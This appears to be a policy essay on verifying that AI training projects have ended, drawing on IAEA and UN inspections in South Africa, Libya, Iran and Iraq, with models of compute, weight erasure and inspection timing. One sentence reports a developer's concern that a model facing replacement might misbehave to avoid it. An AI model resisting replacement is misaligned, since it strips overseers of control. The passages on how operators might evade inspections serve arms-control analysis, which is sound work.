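Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, from 0.7% in natural uranium to about 90% in a typical weapon. Most power reactors use less than 5%, so measuring enrichment helps inspectors tell civilian fuel from bomb material. By contrast, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors at a data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted computations from prohibited ones. Examining the finished model would not fully solve this problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control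 to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that experts can check nuclear measurements against objective standards, while methods for reading a model's inner workings do not yet give evidence that all AI experts would accept.

Inspectors can also do a balance for uranium-235. Enrichment sorts the isotope without creating or destroying it, so, apart from losses and material still inside the plant,

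uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium left over

Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains about 711 kilograms of uranium-235. If it produces 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%, that product contains 360 kilograms of uranium-235, and the leftovers should contain the other 351. The leftovers weigh almost 100 tonnes, so an error of 0.02 percentage points in measuring their enrichment changes the calculated amount of uranium-235 by about 20 kilograms. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb.

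Compute accounting resembles this balance, but unrecorded computing leaves no material to weigh. Inspectors may still find uranium that a plant manager left out of the books, because it exists somewhere, but chips used for an unrecorded week of training look the same afterwards as if they had been idle.

Baker nevertheless concludes that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control has overcome. The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, although earlier, weaker ones repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. His conclusion concerns large-scale training on chips with built-in verification mechanisms, so it does not extend to a project that ended before anyone installed them.

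### South Africa's operating records

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and some of the parts for a seventh, including its uranium core, then dismantled them in secret before it accepted full IAEA inspection in September 1991. It reported its enriched uranium to the agency but not what the uranium had been for. Inspectors therefore had to judge whether the reported stock was complete without knowing about the weapons programme.

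Inspectors reconstructed what South Africa's enrichment plants had produced. The pilot plant, which made the weapons material, had already stopped and was partly dismantled. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the agency asked for accounting and operating records, including electricity use since 1980. Inspectors compared these with records of which parts of the plant had been running and how much uranium had entered and left. They took random samples of the records and studied in detail the periods when output had changed. They also analysed the uranium.

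The records were consistent with the declared output, but the uranium-235 balance had an apparent gap. One likely reason was that the plant had no formal programme for measuring its depleted uranium, which the managers considered nearly worthless. As in the example above, a small error in measuring a large quantity of depleted uranium can make it look as if enough uranium-235 for a bomb is missing.

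President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the weapons programme in March 1993. The IAEA's team went back through many thousands of records, questioned officials and studied technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant, and the gap shrank substantially. In September, the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reported that the amount of weapons-grade uranium the plant could have made was consistent with what South Africa had declared. The discrepancy at a second plant, which made uranium for reactor fuel, remained unresolved.

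Inspectors could do this work only because South Africa had kept records for longer than the five years its agreement required. Many of the plants' records went back to the mid-1970s. According to an account published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, assessing completeness would not have been possible without the surviving 15 years of records. The closest AI counterpart is the training transcript, and South Africa's case is a good argument for requiring operators to keep one. A verifier could check a transcript against the checkpoints, much as the IAEA checked South Africa's records against the uranium. But AI has no equivalent of the uranium balance, which could have exposed production missing from every record.

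Even South Africa's records had gaps. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental devices, because the staff regarded it as ordinary metal. AI developers may be just as careless with the logs of small or failed experiments that Shavit's audit also requires.

The case also shows the value of returning with better information. In 1992 inspectors visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert, took environmental samples and found no evidence of nuclear testing. Their report described a storage building with a large concrete ramp but did not mention test shafts. After the disclosure, South Africa acknowledged that it had drilled two shafts there in the 1970s. In July 1993 inspectors watched workers fill them with sand and reinforced concrete.

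The IAEA and South Africa agreed that the shafts would count as useless once restoring them was harder or more expensive than digging new ones. The agency applied a similar test to weapon parts. This is a useful standard for ended AI projects, but most would fail it, because restarting an idle cluster is far cheaper than building another and loading a checkpoint is far cheaper than repeating the run. South Africa also said that it had disabled some computerised testing equipment by destroying the software. That claim is as hard to prove as the deletion of a model, since someone may have kept a copy.

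The IAEA's work in South Africa continued after 1993. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, by the former IAEA official Olli Heinonen, notes that the agency first included the country in its broadest positive conclusion in its statement for 2010. That conclusion covers undeclared material and activities as well as declared stocks, and it came 19 years after the inspection agreement. Bloomberg's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024) confirmed that the country still has the material. The IAEA monitors the stock remotely around the clock and also makes unannounced visits, according to a government answer published by People's Assembly, a South African parliamentary monitoring site. The uranium could still shorten the path to a new weapons programme, as stored model weights could shorten the path to a new AI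 project.

### The equipment that left Libya

Libya publicly renounced nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on 19 December 2003 and agreed to let inspectors verify that it had dismantled its programmes (Kile, *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological*). It had bought centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but had not built a bomb. Within weeks, IAEA inspectors listed and sealed the sensitive equipment, and American and British personnel removed it from Libya under the IAEA's supervision.

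An analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Kadafi Fulfills Vow to Cede Nuclear Materials* said that "we've taken apart the gun factory" and shipped it to the United States. Because the machines had been removed rather than sealed in place, Libya would have had to buy them again to resume enrichment, while foreign intelligence agencies were watching its suppliers.

An AI agreement could use the same method. Inspectors would match the chips to the inventory from the closing inspection, seal them in crates and move them to a country that both sides accepted. This would work best if the operator cancelled the project early, before it had a capable model to hide, just as Libya gave up its equipment before it had a weapon. An operator that shipped out its chips after completing a training run would still have the weights and could run them on a much smaller cluster.

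The removal was also less complete than it first appeared. In March 2004 a container of centrifuge parts arrived in Libya that authorities had missed when they seized other parts from the cargo ship BBC China the previous October. Libya reported the container and had it shipped out, according to a Reuters story in Business Recorder. A less cooperative government could have kept it. AI inspectors should ask for a list of outstanding orders as well as an inventory, because chips bought before a project ended may arrive months after the closing inspection.

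After Libya's equipment was shipped out, inspectors still had to establish its history. Libya had dismantled some centrifuges and moved them "for security reasons" in April 2002, according to the Acronym Institute, more than a year before it renounced the programme. In August 2004 the IAEA (2004) was still trying to establish where traces of enriched uranium on the centrifuges had come from and how far the weapons work had gone. Inspections continued for years (IAEA, 2008). The Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* reports a later finding that Libya had acquired microfiche designs for a plutonium separation plant in the mid-1980s.

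In the Libyan case, the designs are most like a file of model weights, because anyone could have copied them before inspectors arrived. But a design for a plutonium plant is useless until the plant is built, which takes years. Weights need only enough chips to run them, which the owner may be able to rent by the hour.

### Iranian sites after 16 years

Iran provides the clearest evidence of how long nuclear traces can last. The IAEA has investigated four undeclared sites in Iran where it believes nuclear work took place around the turn of the century or where Iran later stored what was left of it. Its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) assesses each site.

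| Site | What the IAEA believes happened there | What happened to the site | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varamin | Uranium processing at a pilot plant, 1999 to 2003 | Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004 | Uranium particles in samples from August 2020 |
| Turquzabad | Storage of nuclear material or contaminated equipment | Workers scraped the ground from November 2018 | Uranium particles in samples from February 2019 |
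| Marivan | Explosive tests in preparation for using neutron detectors | Buildings partly demolished | Uranium particles in samples from 2020 |
| Lavisan-Shian | Drilling and chemical processing of uranium metal | Iran levelled the site in 2003 and 2004 | No new samples, because the IAEA saw no value in returning |

The particles at Varamin had survived for about 16 years after most of the buildings came down. They are strong evidence that processed uranium was present, but not of who brought it there or why. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Varamin, Marivan and Lavisan-Shian had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, according to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025). Iran rejects this in a reply reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic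 of Iran* (2025). Iran blames the particles on sabotage, says the agency relied on forged documents from Israel, and describes Varamin as a former sodium sulphate works.

Inspectors also could not determine from particles where everything had gone. The IAEA believes that some containers left Turquzabad intact in 2018 for an unknown location, while Iran says that workers dismantled all of them on site. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) notes that the whereabouts of the stored material or equipment remain unknown. Similarly, a perfect record of one AI data centre would not show an inspector where servers or drives went after leaving it.

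Uranium measurements can also reveal discrepancies decades after the work was done. In 2022 the IAEA measured 302.7 kilograms of natural uranium, partly waste from experiments that Iranian scientists had carried out between 1995 and 2000. The waste contained less uranium than Iran had declared in 2003 and 2004. In 2024 the agency told Iran that measurement errors could not explain the shortfall in the uranium balance for the experiments, and Iran called the finding incorrect. Chips leave no comparable waste, so an inspector who opened a server in 2046 could not measure how much training it had done in 2026.

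The AI and nuclear cases are most alike in what happens when monitoring stops. IAEA inspectors lost access to Iran's main enrichment sites after Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. By November 2026 the agency could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

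Inspectors can measure Iran's uranium again if they find it, but they are less likely to be able to work out how many centrifuges Iran built while nobody was counting. The IAEA (2025) has said that it will not be possible to restore its lost knowledge of the production and stock of centrifuges and their parts. A verifier that missed two years of chip production would likewise not know how many chips to look for. Sales records from foreign manufacturers could fill much of the gap for a country that imports its chips, but not for one that makes its own.

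### Erasing weights and keeping them

A good material balance may reveal missing uranium, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place and unchanged. Access logs might record the copying, but an operator that controls the system can delete them.

A verifier can use a proof of secure erasure to confirm that a particular memory no longer contains a model. The verifier disconnects the machine from other computers, fills its entire memory with random data, and then sends it a new random key. The machine must quickly return a hash of the key and everything in the memory. Because random data cannot be compressed, a machine that kept 100 bits of the old weights would have no room for 100 bits of the new data. It would have to guess those bits, with a 1 in 2^100 chance of being right.

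The verifier must know how large the memory is and be sure that no hidden chip or cable can supply the missing data. The test also takes time for large stores. Filling the 2,000 terabytes needed for a thousand checkpoints of a trillion-weight model would take about 44 hours over a 100-gigabit-per-second link.

Even a perfect result covers only the memory that the verifier filled. An engineer could have copied the final checkpoint to a portable drive the day before the test, or the company could hold a backup in another country. A verifier could test every declared drive and still not know whether an undeclared one existed. Weights pose much the same problem as the Libyan microfiche, except that weights are a finished product.

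Developers also have reasons to keep old models. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists (Haggstrom, *On model weight preservation*). Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* cites the downsides of retiring models, including the risk that a model facing replacement will misbehave to avoid it. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first Anthropic model to go through the full process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Retirement took the model out of ordinary service but left its weights intact.

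Anthropic's promise to preserve models would let an auditor examine one years later with better tests. But it would conflict with a treaty that required deletion, and a verifier has to assume that every model the promise covers could return to use. The wording does not cover a checkpoint from a cancelled run that the company never released or used much internally. The company may keep or delete that checkpoint, and outsiders could confirm that the company had kept it but not that it had deleted it.

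### What wears out

An ended AI project loses some of its value if nobody maintains it, because chips fail and owners eventually stop buying spare parts. At the failure rate from the American supercomputing centre discussed earlier, 0.45% a year, more than 95% of a cluster would still work after ten years. Even at ten times that rate, 63% would. Despite physical wear, a large cluster would therefore remain dangerous for longer than most agreements are likely to go without renegotiation.

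Old chips become uncompetitive long before they break, because newer ones do far more work with the same electricity. A company would probably replace them for that reason, but a government secretly trying to cross a fixed limit might not care about the electricity bill, because the old chips can still do as many operations as before.

Staff are harder to keep. Engineers take new jobs and forget fixes that nobody wrote down, which could slow a restart by weeks or months. The loss matters less if the operator has kept the code, the settings and a late checkpoint, and more if a team has to rebuild an unusual training method from memory.

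Models also become outdated, and a company has little commercial reason to revive one that its competitors surpassed three years earlier. But an outdated model can still be dangerous. If it could help someone design a pathogen in 2026, its weights will be just as useful for that in 2036 unless defences have improved. Uranium-235 likewise loses almost none of its usefulness over a human lifetime, but unlike model weights, it cannot be copied.

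### Better algorithms

While hardware ages, better algorithms make it more useful for training. Researchers find ways to reach the same performance with less computation, so the run needed to recreate an old model gets smaller each year. If the compute required falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years

compute needed = original compute / r^t

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two years. If it falls sixfold each year, the same capability would take about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

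In 2024, researchers from Epoch AI and MIT examined language models published between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to a 2.8-fold fall each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei guessed in early 2025 that the annual fall was about fourfold. Threefold is close to the study's central estimate, and sixfold is a fast case just outside its interval. Neither figure is a reliable forecast for dangerous abilities, because the study measured how well models predict text, and its data end before reinforcement learning became a large part of training.

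The effect on hidden clusters is severe. The table shows how long 1,000 H100-equivalents would need to recreate a model that initially takes 10^26 FLOP to train, at the chip speed assumed earlier.

| Years after the project ends | Threefold annual fall | Sixfold annual fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9 years | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 2 | 11 months | 80 days |
| 4 | 36 days | 2 days |

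A cluster of 1,000 chips draws about a megawatt, too little for satellites to find reliably. On the day a project ends, such a cluster poses almost no threat of repeating the project's training run, but four years later it could be a serious threat with the same chips because training methods would have improved. This assumes that methods keep improving at the same pace and that the improvements work at this scale. Progress would probably slow if a global agreement halted most AI research. If only one company had stopped, its competitors would keep publishing better methods that it could use later.

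A fixed limit on training runs weakens in the same way. After two years at the threefold rate, a lawful run of 10^24 FLOP could match a model that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP with today's methods. At the sixfold rate, it could match one that takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. They propose letting governments change the limits after an agreement takes effect and restricting research on better algorithms. The article in War on the Rocks also treats algorithmic efficiency as a separate problem from hidden clusters, because it changes what a given amount of compute can achieve even when everyone complies.

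Lowering the limit to keep up would force inspectors to watch much smaller and more numerous clusters, and more of the work they examined would be harmless. A training run that needs 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^24 after 4.2 years at the threefold rate, or after 2.6 years at the sixfold rate. Nuclear inspectors do not face a comparable change, because better engineering cannot reduce the material needed for a bomb a hundredfold in a few years.

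### Making a restart slower

Governments can lengthen the restart time by making an ended project harder to reassemble. Nobody appears to have published a costed ranking of the ways to do this, so the delays below are rough estimates for a site with 200,000 chips. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, the chips would cost about $6.25 billion to replace. If their useful life is five years, leaving them idle wastes about $1.25 billion a year.

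| Measure, from cheapest to most expensive | Cost to the owner | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software settings that split the cluster | Low, since the chips can do smaller jobs | Hours to days |
| Removing the fast links between chips | New network equipment on restart, and less efficient use until then | Weeks |
| Seals on disconnected or stored chips | Cheap seals, but about $1.25 billion a year in idle hardware | Hours to days |
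| Removing transformers and cooling equipment | Idle hardware plus the cost of refitting the building | Months |
| Moving the chips into foreign custody | Idle hardware plus shipping, storage and guards | Months or years |
| Destroying the chips | About $6.25 billion at once | Months or years |

Seals add almost no delay to a restart because anyone can cut them, so they are useful mainly for revealing one. They suit a short pause, when the owner expects to use the chips again soon. A stronger version would put each chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone breaks in. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated this as moderately feasible and estimated that it would take one to five years to develop. Another option is inference-only chips, which would make training harder while keeping a site in lawful use.

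Removing the fast links gives more delay for the money because the owner can still use the chips to serve customers. The chips could also still train smaller models, so removing the links helps enforce a high limit on compute much better than a low one. Refitting a building that has no transformers would take longer, but the owner could avoid the wait by moving the chips to another site that already had power.

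Foreign custody and destruction both force the owner to find other chips, and how long that takes depends on the market. Without a registry or limits on sales, a rich company could rent a replacement cluster within days, and destroying the old one would achieve little. If governments controlled new purchases, acquiring 200,000 chips might take years. Destruction is more permanent because no later government can hand the chips back. Custody preserves their value and may be easier for an owner to accept, but it requires both countries to trust the host.

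Removing only some of the chips loses its effect as algorithms improve. A cluster of 200,000 chips could repeat a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. If inspectors removed 180,000 of them, the remaining 20,000 would need nearly five months. Better algorithms would cut that back to two weeks within 2.1 years if efficiency rose threefold a year, or within 1.3 years if it rose sixfold a year.

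## How often to return, and when to stop

The faster a site could complete a forbidden training run, the more often inspectors need to return. The IAEA similarly bases its deadlines for detecting diverted nuclear material on how long a country would need to make a bomb from it.

### Deadlines for missing uranium

The IAEA starts from conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn a nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. It makes the worst-case assumption that the country already has hidden plants for the work, has practised with dummy material, and has built the rest of the weapon.

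| Material | Conversion time | Deadline for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| Either, inside spent reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, or thorium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The IAEA's deadlines for detecting missing nuclear material are compromises. A country that diverted plutonium metal could finish making weapon parts from it about three weeks before the deadline. The IAEA can also set a longer deadline for a country where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities.

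Inspectors also need to know how certain they must be. The IAEA designs its sampling for a 90% chance of detecting a diversion where it wants high assurance and a 20% chance where it accepts low assurance. It usually keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% or less.

### Deadlines for a training run

For an ended AI project, the counterpart of conversion time is the time needed to restart and complete a forbidden run. On the same worst-case assumption, the operator has the code and data ready and the chips connected, so nearly all of that time is computation:

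days needed = FLOP in the run / (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × 86,400)

Suppose a former training site still has 100,000 chips, each delivering the 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second assumed earlier. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29 days, and one of 5 × 10^26 takes about 145 days. If nothing at the site keeps a record, inspectors have to arrive during the run to catch it.

If visits come at random, r times a year on average, a run of T days escapes all of them with probability

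e^(−rT/365)

| Average visits a year | Chance of missing the 29-day run | Chance of missing the 145-day run | Average wait for the next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 67% | 12 months |
| 4 | 73% | 20% | 3 months |
| 12 | 39% | 1% | 1 month |
| 29 | 10% | Almost none | 13 days |

Four visits a year protect reasonably well against the longer run but very little against the shorter one. Having a 90% chance of catching the shorter run requires about 29 visits a year. By comparison, Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, which is a little over two per facility. Wasil and colleagues note that New START gave each side 18 inspections a year for the other's entire strategic arsenal.

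The formula assumes inspectors will recognise a forbidden run if they arrive during one. If they recognise it only half the time, they need 58 visits a year. They might recognise it less often at a site that serves customers, and Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need activity logs from the chips to detect unauthorised training. The formula also counts a visit on the last day of the run as a success. To catch the run in its first half, when stopping it would still prevent most of the training, inspectors would need to double the number of visits again, to 116 a year.

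An operator with a late checkpoint needs even less time to finish a run. If it cancelled the 10^26 FLOP run at 90% completion, it could finish in three days, and inspectors would need about 290 visits a year. Under the limit of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, the site could complete a banned run in seven hours. Catching that would take eight visits a day, so visits cannot enforce such a limit. Scher and colleagues would require the owner to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify well enough, and inspectors or approved devices would continually check that the chips stayed off.

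The right interval between visits also gets shorter as training methods improve. At the threefold annual rate of improvement used earlier, 29 visits a year would have to increase to 87 after one year to give the same protection.

### When the site keeps a record

Seals, power meters and activity logs can preserve evidence of a run until the next visit. Inspectors who come every three months, on dates the operator knows, would miss every 29-day run if they relied on what they saw that day. With a reliable record, they would discover the run no more than 91 days after it began. That could still be too late, since the operator might have finished 62 days earlier and copied the weights elsewhere.

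Whether discovering a violation two months after training ended is too late depends on the agreement's purpose. If the finished model could help someone make a pathogen the day after training ended, discovery two months later might allow governments to punish the operator but not to contain the model. If the purpose is to stop one country from gaining a lasting lead, two months may be soon enough. Shavit suggests that a verifier who wants to catch a run before it finishes could look for runs a fraction of the forbidden size and inspect chips on a rolling basis instead of in rounds.

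Devices could also send their readings to the verifier every day, which would remove the wait for the next visit. The remaining delay would be the time needed to interpret the data, which could be long because the methods Baker and colleagues describe for doing so are still unfinished. Daily readings would reveal more about the owner's business than quarterly visits would.

Inspections could begin sooner than monitoring of this kind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them as deployable now, though labour-intensive. It also describes a four-level scale for AI audits. The highest level combines short-notice visits, checks on the chips' own reports, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring. The researchers who proposed the scale consider that level not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.

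### Choosing the day of a visit

Since the 1960s, mathematicians have studied the timing of inspections as a game between an inspector with limited resources and someone who may cheat. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simple condition for deterrence. If d is the gain from an undetected violation and b is the loss from a detected one, the inspected party does better by complying when the chance of escaping detection is below

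1 / (1 + d/b)

With four random visits a year, the 29-day run has a 73% chance of escaping detection, so the penalty would have to be at least 2.7 times the gain to deter it. With 29 visits, a penalty of one ninth of the gain would be enough. An agreement can therefore partly make up for infrequent visits with severe penalties, provided the operator believes that governments would impose them.

Limiting the number of visits creates a problem because the operator can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) generalises a classic model by the mathematician Melvin Dresher, in which an inspector spreads a few visits over a larger number of periods and the other side sees each visit as it happens. In a small version, the inspector has one visit to use in a year divided into two halves. The operator gains one point if it restarts without being caught, loses one if it is caught, and scores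 zero if it complies.

If the visit comes in the first half, the operator can safely restart in the second. The inspector's best strategy is to visit in the first half with probability one third, but the operator can still expect to gain a third of a point by cheating. If the operator could not tell whether the visit had happened, the inspector could choose either half with equal probability, and the expected gain from cheating would fall to zero.

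Avenhaus reaches a similar result for how long a violation goes undetected. His model has one lighter visit during the year and a thorough inspection at the end that finds any violation. If the operator sees the lighter visit and it always detects a violation already under way, the best date is halfway through the year, and a violator can go undetected for six months. If the visit detects only half of violations, the best date is after four months, and a violator can expect to go undetected for eight. If the operator cannot observe the visit, the inspector should choose the date at random. With a visit that always detects, this reduces the violator's expected time undetected from six months to about 4.4.

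An operator will almost certainly notice inspectors in its own building, but it need not know which stored records an auditor is examining in another city, so a remote audit could provide the secrecy that physical visits lack. For physical visits, the treaty could set the same small chance of an inspection every day instead of a fixed annual number, so that a visit on one day would not change the chance of another the next. Under a yearly quota like the INF Treaty's, an operator that has just received the year's last visit knows that no more will come until the new year.

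More visits also bring diminishing returns. *Imperfect Inspection Games* treats the harm from a violation as depending on how long it goes undetected, and weighs this harm against the cost of each inspection. Going from four random visits a year to 12 shortens the average wait for the next visit by two months, but going from 12 to 24 shortens it by only about two weeks.

More frequent visits also produce more false alarms. If each visit had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a site visited 29 times a year would have a 77% chance of at least one that year. Avenhaus finds that when false alarms are possible and the inspector decides each time whether to verify, the inspected party will sometimes cheat. The inspector can restore full compliance by committing to verify every time and announcing in advance the false-alarm rate it will accept, as long as the tests are sensitive enough. For an AI agreement,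 this supports publishing the inspectorate's error rates while keeping the details of its tests secret.

### Visits after an alarm or an accusation

Inspectors making random visits spend most of their time at sites where nothing is wrong. Visits triggered by anomalies use that time better, provided the agreement defines an anomaly in advance. The IAEA's examples include refusing access, changing a facility without reporting it, departing from agreed record-keeping, and breaking a seal. At a former training site, the equivalents would be a locked hall, unreported cooling equipment, gaps in the power log, and a reconnected cable. The rule is easier to apply because inspectors don't have to prove that anyone trained a model or judge what the chips were computing.

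Triggered visits depend on the sensors, which a disguised training run might not set off. Some random visits are therefore still necessary, partly to check that the sensors work.

Governments rarely demand challenge inspections, and none has done so under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would let a member request a search of up to 1,000 square kilometres, as Wasil and colleagues describe, but the treaty is not in force.

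Demanding extra access can expose a serious problem without getting inspectors into the sites, as happened to the IAEA in North Korea. After inconsistencies appeared in the country's declared nuclear material, the agency asked for access to further sites. North Korea refused, and in 1993 it announced that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Inspectors should rely mainly on random and triggered visits to check former AI sites. Challenge inspections are more useful for suspected undeclared clusters, where inspectors have no routine right of entry. The record of challenge inspections gives little reason to expect governments to use them often.

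### Iraq, 1991 to 2007

Even a good inspection schedule needs an end, and the Security Council took 16 years to end inspections in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, longer-range missiles and nuclear weapons programme, and to destroy banned items under international supervision. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest.

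That summer, Iraq secretly destroyed large quantities of banned weapons. It blew up missiles and warheads, buried the remains in the desert, and melted down other items. It did not tell UNSCOM until March 1992. In 1997 it admitted in a letter that the destruction was "carried out entirely unrecorded", because nobody had expected to have to prove it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reports that Iraq hid some missile-making equipment instead, and that it did not destroy at least three banned missiles that summer. Iraq's account was therefore true for many weapons but not all, and inspectors had no records to show which.

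The nerve agent VX was among the hardest cases. Iraq said it had destroyed all the VX it had made, the key ingredients, about 150 tonnes of other chemicals, and the documents. UNMOVIC (2005), the inspection body that succeeded UNSCOM, concluded that the destruction had prolonged verification, removed essential physical evidence and left serious uncertainty about how much VX Iraq had produced. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, UNSCOM also could not account for some 16,000 empty munitions and 550 filled with mustard agent, mainly because of the unrecorded destruction.

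UNSCOM reported that it had to revise some early favourable findings that had generally rested on accepting Iraq's declarations at face value (United Nations, 1999). It then had to do unplanned forensic work, searching for documents and physical remains to reconstruct what Iraq had destroyed.

The inspectors withdrew from Iraq in 1998, and UNMOVIC did not begin inspections there until November 2002, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. UNMOVIC sorted the unresolved questions about missiles, munitions, and chemical and biological weapons into 29 groups. For each group, it set out the evidence and the remaining doubts, and suggested how Iraq could resolve them. Its inspectors left in March 2003, shortly before the American-led invasion, with important questions still open. American-led investigators later found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical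 weapons in 1991.

The inspection mandate continued for four years after the invasion. The United States and Britain wanted the closing resolution to mention the investigators' findings. Russia objected that UNMOVIC had not seen the material behind them and preferred that UNMOVIC write its own final report. Meanwhile, UNMOVIC kept reporting to the Council but had no substantial functions, according to Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council's work.

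The Council ended the mandate on 29 June 2007 by 14 votes to none, with Russia abstaining. Demetrius Perricos, UNMOVIC's head, told members that there could not be "complete certainty" about Iraq's disarmament, according to an American diplomatic cable that Scoop published as *Security Council Votes to Terminate Unmovic*. He warned that weapons scientists and more than 7,900 items with both civilian and military uses might remain in the country, Arms Control Today reports. The Council reaffirmed Iraq's obligation to stay disarmed, and the United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors’ Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007) records that the Council demanded strict control of the archives. The Council also invited Iraq to report within a year on its progress in joining the general arms control treaties. Iraq joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2009, which made it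 subject to routine inspection.

Iraq is an extreme case. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes the inspection regime as unique because the Security Council imposed it after a war. The United States and China would have to consent to AI inspections, and neither would probably accept 16 years of unresolved questions.

### What would justify closing a file

The clearest lesson from Iraq is that an AI operator should leave its servers, logs and weights alone until the closing inspection. According to the Commonwealth Institute, confidence in Iraq was highest for the items that inspectors had destroyed, removed or made harmless themselves. If an operator wiped everything the week before the inspection, even in good faith, inspectors would have to verify destruction they had not seen, as UNSCOM did in 1992.

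Inspectors also need to decide how much doubt they can accept, because they could never close an investigation if they demanded complete certainty. The IAEA treats a discrepancy as a possible anomaly once it reaches a significant quantity, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. An AI inspectorate could similarly keep investigating while the unexplained computation was large enough for a forbidden run, and stop once it was smaller. This would work well under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but under a limit of 10^24, ordinary measurement errors at a large site would be enough to keep the investigation open.

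For a completed or cancelled run, a reasonable closing file would contain a chip inventory that inspectors had sampled, a training transcript that had survived partial re-execution, and compute accounts without a large gap. It would also record who held each known copy of the weights, and former staff's answers to the same questions. It would be useful for inspectors to follow UNMOVIC's method and tell the operator what evidence would settle the question of each missing item, so that an honest operator had a way to end the inspections.

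Such a file could settle what happened during the old project, but it could not prove that no secret copy of the weights existed. Similarly, a series of clean visits can make it unlikely that a site has been training secretly, but the operator could still start the day after the last visit. Suppose inspectors initially put the chance of secret training at 10%, and each visit would detect it half the time. After four clean visits, the chance that training has been under way throughout falls below 1%.

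### Three ways to stop

The safest time to stop is once the chips are gone. The IAEA ends its checks on nuclear material once the material has been consumed, is too diluted for nuclear use, or is practically impossible to recover. It also ends them in the exporting country once the receiving country has taken responsibility for the material. Under similar rules for chips, inspections would end once inspectors had seen the chips destroyed, or once the new owner had confirmed their arrival and accepted inspection, but not merely because the hall was empty.

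A site could also leave the inspection list with some chips still in place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends excluding computing equipment that could not support a large training run, to reduce the cost of verification. At the speed assumed earlier, about 1,600 chips would need five years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. If the limit were set there, a site with fewer chips could come off the list, as long as the verifier also checked that the owner was not combining it with other sites. Governments would have to lower the limit as training methods improved.

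A fixed term, like the ten years of access to converted chemical plants, is easier to negotiate because the owner knows when inspections will end. But the danger doesn't necessarily end with the term. A cluster kept in working order can restart as quickly in the eleventh year as in the first, and an operator that intends to cheat can wait until inspections stop. A fixed term makes more sense for investigating what a site did in the past, because inspectors learn less from each further search. If the chips are still there when the term ends, the site should be reviewed instead of automatically released from inspection.

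Moving to routine monitoring suits most former training sites better, because most will keep their chips. Inspectors would close the special file on the old project and check the site under the same rules as any other large data centre. Iraq made a similar change when it moved from a special mandate to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The IAEA also reduces, but does not stop, its checks at some facilities once it is satisfied about a country as a whole.

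No such routine system exists for AI, so if a government closed a file today, nobody would take over responsibility for the site. Until one exists, an agreement would have to keep former sites on its own inspection list for as long as they held enough chips to break the limit. It would also need a rule for reopening closed files. The anomalies that trigger a visit could be grounds for reopening a file, provided the inspectorate had kept the old inventory and hashes for comparison.
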